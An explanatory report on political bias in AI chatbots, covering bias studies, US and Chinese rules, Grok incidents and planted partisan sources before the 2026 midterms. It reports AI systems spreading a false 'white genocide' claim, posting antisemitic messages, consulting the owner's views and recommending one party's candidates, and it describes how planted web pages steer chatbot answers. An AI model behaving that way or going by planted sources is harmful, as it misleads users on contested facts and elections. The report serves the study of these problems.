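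The chatbot could also decline to take a view, and perhaps just explain which states have the death penalty. Or it could match public opinion. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup polls cited in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul, 2026), so in the US the chatbot would favour keeping executions. In a country where most people oppose executions, it would favour ending them.

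Accuracy alone can't settle the question, because people who agree about deterrence may still disagree about whether the state should kill. Combining several senses of neutrality doesn't remove the need for judgement either. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, sets eight conditions for a neutral article, including presenting all significant viewpoints in proportion and not exaggerating fringe views. Applying these two conditions requires someone to decide which views are significant and which are fringe.

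### Where a slant comes from

One source of political bias is the training text. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that this data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. Human raters are another source. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. If 60% of a company's raters lean left and each rater prefers answers they agree with, left-leaning answers will win 60% of the comparisons, and training will favour those answers even though nobody has written a rule about politics.

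Companies also write rules about politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several for Claude, including avoiding unsolicited political opinions and preferring neutral terms to loaded ones. The company puts these rules in Claude's system prompt and has found that the prompt can make a substantial difference. It also rewards Claude in training for answers that fit traits such as not being identifiable as conservative or liberal.

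Written rules don't always overcome the rest of a model's training. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. Grok's answers also leaned left more often than right, despite its owner's stated aims.

A model's measured politics also depend on the language of the question. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight open-weight models the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. The study sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in all), wording, answer format and other details. Most models came out left-wing and libertarian on average, but their positions moved considerably with the language, the instructions and the format. Chatterjee attributes the differences between languages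 to drift in the scores, not to the model reasoning from a different culture. A single Compass score is therefore a poor guide to the answers a Danish or Hindi speaker will get.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Post asked six models political questions. The models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions for an earlier study. The Post told the models to answer in at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without using the first person. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

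The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. For example, it backed a single-payer health system and opposed the death penalty. DeepSeek V4 Pro offered only left-leaning arguments in 70% of answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time and was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory.

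These percentages fit a set of 30 questions, so Claude and Grok differ by one answer and GPT-5.5 and Gemini by 22. To check that the answers were stable, the Post asked each question five times and used a small OpenAI model to sort the replies. The model's sorting matched the reporter's 98% of the time, and the overall shares changed little.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit probably makes one-sided answers more common, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fitted two sides into 30 words almost every time.

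The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a chatbot that supplied them for balance would be less accurate. This objection applies to some questions more than others. For example, GPT-5.5 favoured abolishing the electoral college, a position that doesn't follow from any scientific finding.

### What the developers measured

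OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
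- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

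Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the model helped equally with both. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Meta's Llama 4 had the lowest score, at 66%, and refused most often, at 9%.

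Anthropic's results can be set beside the Post's for the four companies that appear in both, though the models are from different generations:

| Model family | Anthropic: even-handed (higher is better) | Schaul: only left-leaning arguments (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% | 7% |
| Grok | 96% | 40% |
| Claude | 95% | 43% |
| GPT | 89% | 80% |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But the four score similarly on Anthropic's test and very differently on the Post's. Anthropic mostly tells a model which side to argue and checks whether it works equally hard for either. The Post asks an open question and records which side the model chooses. A model that works equally hard for any side it is assigned, but always chooses the same side when asked an open question, would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's.

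### How questions and graders shape a score

The mix of questions can change a test's result even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.02 for bias on calm questions and 0.20 on charged ones. In a test where two questions in five are charged, as in OpenAI's, its average is 0.092. If only one question in 20 were charged, the same chatbot would average 0.029. Both figures are correct, but the lower one better describes ordinary use, and the higher one is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix.

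Results depend partly on the grader's standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each used as its grader a model that it was also testing. Anthropic compared its grader with GPT-5 and found that they agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement between two models may mean that they are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed mostly over Llama 4. The GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

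The encyclopedia audit used AI judges chosen partly for their ideological variety, because most leading models have similar political leanings. This variety helps only if the judges' leanings roughly cancel out, and checking that requires some other measure of neutrality.

Another approach is to ask the public. In the study that supplied the Post's questions, a representative sample of 10,000 Americans judged whether answers seemed slanted. Many Democrats, as well as Republicans, thought most models leaned left. Andrew Hall of Stanford, who worked on the study, said people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party's views. According to Stanford GSB, the researchers also found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and that more users trusted the resulting answers.

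This finding seems to conflict with evidence that people prefer models that agree with them. People may value balance when they rate answers in a survey but prefer agreement when they use a chatbot themselves. Perceived slant is also a poor measure of actual slant when the public is misinformed. If half the raters wrongly believe that crime has risen, an accurate answer will look slanted to them, and training a chatbot on their ratings would make it less truthful.

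### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. Every answer takes some position, and even the ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance. Moving to the middle of the political spectrum doesn't make a system neutral, because the middle is also a position. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Developers also face technical obstacles, since they start from biased data and a model's answers vary at random.

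They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so:

| Approach | What a user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | A related fact | The choice of fact can hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label | A labelled slant can still persuade |
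| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whoever asks | That answer may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that shares the user's leanings | Reinforces what people already think |
| System transparency | An account of the chatbot's leanings | Reveals the slant without removing it |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse people |

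The argument succeeds against anyone who wants a chatbot to be neutral in every sense at once, as the death penalty example shows. It is less convincing against a single, well-defined sense. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where M is the system, x is a question, and K and L are two sets of facts about the person asking. An auditor could ask how to register to vote, once as a user in Texas and once as a user in California, and compare the replies. A chatbot can pass that test. It would still have taken the position that both users deserve the same help, but few people on either side would object.

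The claim about silence is also too general. A chatbot that declines to discuss the death penalty does nothing to change the law in states that execute people or in states that have stopped. Silence favours the status quo, which may be conservative in one place and liberal in another.

Randomness in a model's answers is a more practical problem. A model that argued for abolition half the time and against it the other half would be balanced on average, but each user would hear only one side. Auditors therefore need to check individual answers as well as averages.

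Fisher and colleagues also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented a range of views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o graded the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 75% of a small sample. On questions about universal human rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, so they counted it against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it gave several viewpoints, which it did 69% of the time. Many people would agree with that choice, but deciding where balance should stop is a political judgement that every test of neutrality has to make.

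### A body to judge what AI systems say

If every standard contains such judgements, it matters who makes them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues proposed two kinds of institution to enforce their ban on negligent falsehoods. Adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements when somebody challenged them. Certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was robustly truthful. An industry could set up these bodies itself, or a government could create them by law.

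They gave two reasons for not just extending the rules that apply to people. First, penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine. Second, strict rules would have fewer drawbacks for AI, because few people think an AI system has a right to lie, and inspectors could automate much of the checking. They preferred to judge the statement rather than the harm it caused, since tracing harm is slow and would miss victims who never learned they had been deceived.

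An adjudicator of this kind could rule on whether a chatbot had misreported the number of executions last year, but not on whether executions are just, so the proposal covers neutrality only in the sense of accuracy. Besides the risk of political capture, Evans and colleagues worried that an official arbiter of accuracy might entrench current opinion. As safeguards, they proposed targeting only egregious untruths, letting AI systems propose unconventional theories, not tying rulings closely to precedent, and keeping the rules from affecting human speech.

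Bailey and Schneider (2023), in *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True*, objected to treating AI as an arbiter at all. They argued that a justified belief needs a transparent process behind it, which chatbots lack. An adjudicating body would partly answer this objection if it published its reasons, but users would still have to trust it.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

The United States uses federal purchasing rules, rather than an adjudicator, to promote neutrality in language models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools"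 that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order's supporters can point to the real failures it cites, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for others. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise evidence has good reason to want accurate summaries. According to the order, the government should also hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy. Developers may still build in partisan judgements if users asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can make such judgements visible by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which resembles the system transparency that Fisher and colleagues recommend.

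The order's weakness is that it names one side's ideas as dogma. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both, and a user might ask a model what the evidence shows. If some evidence supported either concept, the truth-seeking principle would require the model to say so, but a cautious vendor might fear that this would violate the neutrality principle.

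The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to adjust it for both. At the signing, Trump urged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025), which suggests he hoped for effects beyond procurement.

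The Post's results don't show such an effect. Most of the models it tested still leaned left eleven months after the order. But agencies didn't have to update their purchasing policies until March, and the Post tested models that any developer can rent, not versions configured for the government.

### From principle to contract

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office's (OMB's) guidance for carrying out the order, is milder than the order's title. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, they can also request system prompts, details of filters, and the results of bias tests, including tests with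 paired prompts like Anthropic's.

The guidance mainly requires disclosure, though an agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It does not ban any particular model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. It exempts national security systems and free open-source models, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

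The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause that included the unbiased AI principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft. A weaker final version took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

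So the clause keeps the contractor's duty to be accurate but largely drops the duty to be neutral. It also lets the government run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. Claude and Grok did very well on Anthropic's test and much worse on the Post's, so an official who could pick the test could probably find one that a disfavoured company would fail. Evans and colleagues wanted safeguards against this kind of capture. Publishing the questions and grading rules before testing would be a modest safeguard.

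According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, with public comment. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that makes compliance with both principles mandatory and supplies model contract language, which each branch can adapt to the risk of the purchase.

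### China's content rules

China's rules cover chatbots offered to the public, not just those the state buys. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. They also direct providers to make answers more accurate, but the political limits still apply where the two conflict. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern China's political system and history, so a provider can't comply by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

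The US government would struggle to impose rules like these. Fisher and colleagues note that the First Amendment protects companies' speech, and that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation as a form of speech. Officials can more easily refuse to buy a model than forbid it, but losing federal contracts may be enough to change a company's behaviour.

Some Chinese models treat countries unevenly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. The test doesn't show whether this pattern came from content rules, training text or something else. On American questions, DeepSeek's slant in the Post's test was close to that of GPT-5.5, so a state that controls some of a model's answers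 doesn't necessarily control the rest.

OMB's guidance addresses this kind of foreign influence. Agencies that want more information can ask vendors to disclose any changes made to satisfy another government's rules. Agencies are not required to ask when they download a model under a free open-source licence, which is how many people obtain Qwen and DeepSeek.

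## How the owner of Grok has influenced its answers

A chatbot's owner can change its answers directly, while governments influence chatbots through rules and contracts. Musk has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking". Outsiders know a good deal about how its answers have changed because some of the changes failed publicly. Three of these failures came in 2025, when Musk's company xAI owned Grok.

### South Africa in a reply about baseball

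On 14 May 2025, in replies to unrelated questions, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the country where Musk was born. One question came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

xAI explained, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to review changes more strictly and to monitor Grok around the clock, as Gonzales reported in eWeek. It admitted that the change had bypassed its existing review process but, Neowin (2025) noted, did not say who was responsible.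 xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

By xAI's own account, somebody deliberately gave Grok an instruction about what to say. Nobody has established who did it or whether Musk knew. Musk had spoken publicly about the treatment of white South African farmers, which explains why people suspected him but doesn't show that he ordered the change. The instruction was easy to notice because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, it might have stayed in place much longer.

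### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In early July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company later blamed an outdated set of instructions, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). The instructions told Grok to be "maximally based" (slang for being true to oneself that the far right has adopted), not to fear offending "politically correct" people, and to mimic the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said this made Grok mirror X's users too closely.

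The instructions show that xAI wanted a provocative chatbot at some point, but they don't show that it wanted an antisemitic one. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Someone who read these instructions beforehand might have expected Grok to be rude, but not to call itself "MechaHitler".

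Musk's own comments are better evidence of what he was trying to do. A user complained that the latest Grok accepted that people are causing climate change, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that right-wing extremists commit more political violence than left-wing ones. According to Techdirt, Musk replied that when he tried to make Grok less "woke" it turned into "mechahitler" too easily. Musk was plainly trying to change the model's politics. Techdirt also takes the reply as an admission that he wanted Grok to reject facts, which is more than he said, although at least the first two statements in the complaint are well established.

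### Searches for Musk's opinions

Within days, users noticed that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a contested question. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Gizmodo reports that the screen displayed "Considering Elon Musk's views" while Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages. It then answered "Israel". Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the search on the first attempt. The Decoder (2025) reports that other users saw the same behavior when they asked about abortion and immigration. Howard found that less sensitive subjects did not trigger it.

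Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk's views. Willison, quoted in LPCentre (2025), saw "a good chance this behaviour is unintended". xAI similarly explained that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI said it had changed the prompt to prevent this.

The company displayed the searches to users, so it probably wasn't trying to hide them, although Techdirt calls them deliberate deception. Intent also matters less here than it did in May. Whatever the cause, a user who asked about immigration could get an answer that drew on the owner's opinion, which the user hadn't asked for.

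### The owner's levers

If a company publishes its system prompt, outsiders can read it, though they have to trust that the published version is the one in use. Retraining is slower and more expensive than editing a prompt, and it leaves no instructions to read. Outsiders may notice that the answers have changed without being able to tell which training examples or ratings caused the change.

An owner can also change which sources a chatbot searches and how it ranks them. Users can check the pages it cites but usually can't see the ones it left out. The owner can also replace the model or its settings while keeping the product's name. Users can detect an unannounced change of this kind only if someone asked the same questions before and after it.

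These methods can have the same effect. If a chatbot became more favourable to tax cuts overnight, the cause could be a new prompt, a different model or a new ranking of economics websites.

### A silent change in November 2025

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) happened to be testing Grok before and after such a change. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, they asked chatbots to rate from 0 to 100 how well science supported a statement based on ethnonationalist writing. The statement begins with accepted ideas about evolution and concludes that populations benefit from keeping themselves genetically distinct, a conclusion that mainstream evolutionary biologists reject.

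In the first round of tests, which ended on 3 November, Grok's scores on its website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. In the next round, which began on 8 November, they settled at 70 to 75. Through the API, the programming interface that developers use, Grok 4's average stayed at about 25 throughout. xAI documented no change, but on 7 November Musk reposted a message that cited internal sources about an update to Grok's prompts.

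Scarso and colleagues call this a silent patch. A new prompt may not fully explain the change. When queried through the API later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored the statement at exactly 70 every time. The website may therefore have started sending questions to another model, still under the name Grok.

By February 2026 the website had changed again. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the website it gave zero in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction rather than a judgement, because versions of Grok that reasoned before answering gave moderate scores. Other companies' systems also varied. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 runs on its website but gave it 25 every time through the API.

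The study covers only one statement and relatively few website runs, but the differences are large enough to show that API tests can badly misrepresent what ordinary users see.

### Who should I vote for?

About two weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections, the research group Convovo published *Ask a Model to Take a Side*, a study with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, through their APIs, whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. In each prompt, they named only the race, asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge. Both models could search the web, and each answered every question three times.

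The results below combine two sources. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) took counts from Convovo's public data. *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), from the French site Begeek, describes a smaller test without web search.

| Result | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| With search: total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
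| Favoured party's share of those | 92% Republican | 97% Democratic |
| Without search: refusals in 30 races | 27 | 5 |
| Democrats chosen | 3 | 24 |
| Republicans chosen | 0 | 1 |

The percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates. Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of all its answers, while GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of its answers. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

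Grok and GPT also used different sources and searched for different topics. Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. It also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT searched more often for positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes researched only the Democrat. Grok compared the two candidates more often, and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican had a serious controversy.

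Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is largely in its weights, whereas Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. The evidence is stronger for GPT, which kept choosing Democrats without the web. Grok's refusals hide any preference it may have learned in training, which could still affect the search terms it writes. In another test without search, the researchers supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok still refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT, so it probably wasn't refusing just because it didn't know who was running.

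Each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. These may be political instructions or ordinary directions for using the search tool, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said the test did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT, but Parikh reported getting similar recommendations from the apps with simple prompts.

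Grok had not always favoured Republicans. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket on a sample Virginia ballot. The report relies on a few users' screenshots and concerns an earlier version of Grok, so it suggests a reversal but doesn't explain it. Musk has an obvious interest in Grok favouring Republicans, since Begeek puts his support for Republican candidates at more than $445 million, but the study doesn't show that he asked for this.

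### Grokipedia's choice of authorities

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, in October 2025. Grok also selects the citations, and readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles. The owner of such an encyclopedia can influence which institutions readers treat as authorities, as well as what the articles say.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects. Academic work made up about 27% of citations in Wikipedia and 10% in Grokipedia, while news reports made up 44% and 31%. The share of citations to charities and think tanks was 2.7 times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to user-generated material, such as personal blogs and social media posts, was 4.9 times as high.

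The difference between the two encyclopedias' sources varied widely by article. The mix was almost the same for Switzerland and San Francisco, but very different for the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* summarises an earlier comparison of nearly 18,000 articles, which also found a political difference in the news outlets cited.

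These figures don't measure accuracy, since a think-tank paper can be right and a journal article wrong. Also, an AI model sorted the citations into categories, some of which overlap. But changing the sources can change an article's emphasis even if every sentence has a citation. A history of a war that relies on advocacy groups will probably cover different questions from one that relies on academic historians.

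By September 2026, Grokipedia cited itself 269 times across 29 of the 1,000 articles. These citations provide no independent support, because Grok wrote both pages. Mehdizadeh and colleagues could not tell whether Grokipedia's choice of sources comes from its instructions, its search system or the model.

### Musk's case for a counterweight

Musk argues that rival systems have a left-wing slant and that Grok corrects for it. He made the same case for Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia. Some evidence supports his complaint about rivals. Most of the chatbots in the Washington Post's test leaned left, and GPT-6.1 Sol was even more one-sided than Grok in Convovo's study. JD Vance, the US vice president, has also claimed that people who build AI will push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance seems to make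 an exception for Musk, whom Molloy considers the only owner caught doing this.

However, a slant in the other direction doesn't make Grok neutral. Two chatbots with opposite slants balance each other only for people who consult both, and Republicans already send Grok more fact-checking requests than Democrats do. People who use only the chatbot that suits them would hear one side more often.

The argument also can't justify factual errors. Most of Grok's competitors had rated the ethnonationalist statement poorly for good scientific reasons, so Grok's high scores for it did not correct a bias. If Musk believes that rivals omit relevant conservative evidence, Grok could present that evidence and indicate how strong it is without recommending a party.

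### Safeguards that would have exposed the changes

No single safeguard would have caught everything:

| Change | Published prompts | Repeated outside tests | Version log |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, May 2025 | Yes, if the file matched the live prompt | Yes, because unrelated questions triggered it | Yes, unless the person also bypassed the log |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | The wording, but not its effect | Only if testers included provocative posts | The date the old instructions returned |
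| Searches for Musk's posts | No, since no instruction required them | Yes, on contested questions | Only that Grok 4 was new |
| Website scores, November 2025 | Only if the prompt caused the change | Yes | Yes, if it covered models and settings |
| Election advice, October 2026 | Only if the hidden text caused it | Yes | Only with earlier results for comparison |

xAI had promised to publish its prompts before four of these five changes. The promise made its instructions easier to examine, but it didn't give Convovo's researchers a way to read the 1,240 extra tokens. An outside auditor with access to the company's servers could confirm that the published prompt is complete and in use. A version log would need similar protection. If employees write the entries themselves, someone who skips the review process can skip the log too, so the software should record each change automatically.

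Outside tests are the most broadly useful safeguard because they check the answers themselves, regardless of how the company influenced them. They work best when researchers repeat the same questions and keep the old results. Researchers can easily automate tests of the API, but Scarso and colleagues had to test the websites by hand. Companies could make such testing much easier by giving independent researchers automated access to the same product that the public uses.

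## Planted sources in chatbot answers before the 2026 US midterms

People outside an AI company can also change a chatbot's answers by publishing pages that it finds when it searches the web. In the months before the November 2026 midterms, chatbots often cited partisan sites that looked like local newspapers, as well as a voter guide that one person had built with AI.

### How a planted page reaches an answer

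Gadget Review's *Google's AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a harmless demonstration in which a journalist claimed in a blog post to be a world-champion hot-dog eater. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search features repeated this as fact. Presumably nobody else had written about the journalist's hot-dog eating, so no other page contradicted the post. The same trick would be much harder with a subject that thousands of pages cover.

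Many election questions resemble the hot-dog case, because few reporters cover a typical local race. Publishers also try to keep chatbots from using some of the coverage that exists. In 2024 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to use their pages. Newspapers that sell subscriptions or licences have a reason to do this that sites created to spread a political message lack, so the pages open to a chatbot may be more partisan than the web as a whole.

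The United States has many such sites. NewsGuard had identified at least 1,265 partisan outlets posing as local news by June 2024, more than the country's 1,213 daily local newspapers, according to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024). Critics call them "pink slime", after a cheap filler in processed meat. *“Pink Slime”*, from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found that both progressive and conservative funders backed them, although one network, Metric Media, accounted for the vast majority. Most of the sites carried no locally reported news. Their owners also used social media advertisements and printed mailers to reach voters, so a site can end up in a chatbot's answer even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

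### The audit of partisan local sites

Two new publications, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered Alaska's closely fought Senate race in 2026. Their names didn't indicate who owned them. In August the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local outlet, reported that an organisation called American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator.

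NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would pass on information from partisan news sites. Its analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers. Of these, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the figures.

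ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. With 24 answers per chatbot, one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four points, so the smaller differences between chatbots mean little. The overall rate is also a poor estimate of how often voters see these sites cited, because NewsGuard built the test around these 12 sites.

A citation doesn't show how much of an answer came from the cited site. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 151,872 answers and about 1.57 million citations, or about ten per answer. A partisan page cited alongside nine other sources may have contributed only a date. In 7.7% of the answers in NewsGuard's study, however, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text of its answer.

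Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These add up to the overall share of 48.2%, so apparently no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain the gap even if the chatbots had no political bias. If so, a group could influence the answers by publishing more than its opponents.

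The answers were not necessarily false. A partisan site can report one candidate's scandal accurately and ignore the other candidate's, and a chatbot that summarises the site will mislead users without stating anything untrue. NewsGuard didn't measure whether users believed the answers or changed their votes. It also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells source ratings that appear inside chatbots.

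### One person's voter guide

Several chatbots relied on the Ballot Brief, a one-person election website that Ben Torres Ezrick controls and built using AI. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes the site as designed to influence chatbots' answers about the election. The article quotes tests by Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post, in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Copilot had cited partisan sites less often than ChatGPT in NewsGuard's audit, so a chatbot that avoids one doubtful source may still depend heavily on another.

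Claude's behaviour is the most informative. In the first round of tests it used established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the second it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. A shortage of good pages can't fully explain this, because Claude had already found better ones. The site may have risen in the search rankings, or Anthropic may have changed the model or its search tool, but outsiders can't tell which.

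### A test with foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better when the planted material came from foreign governments. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

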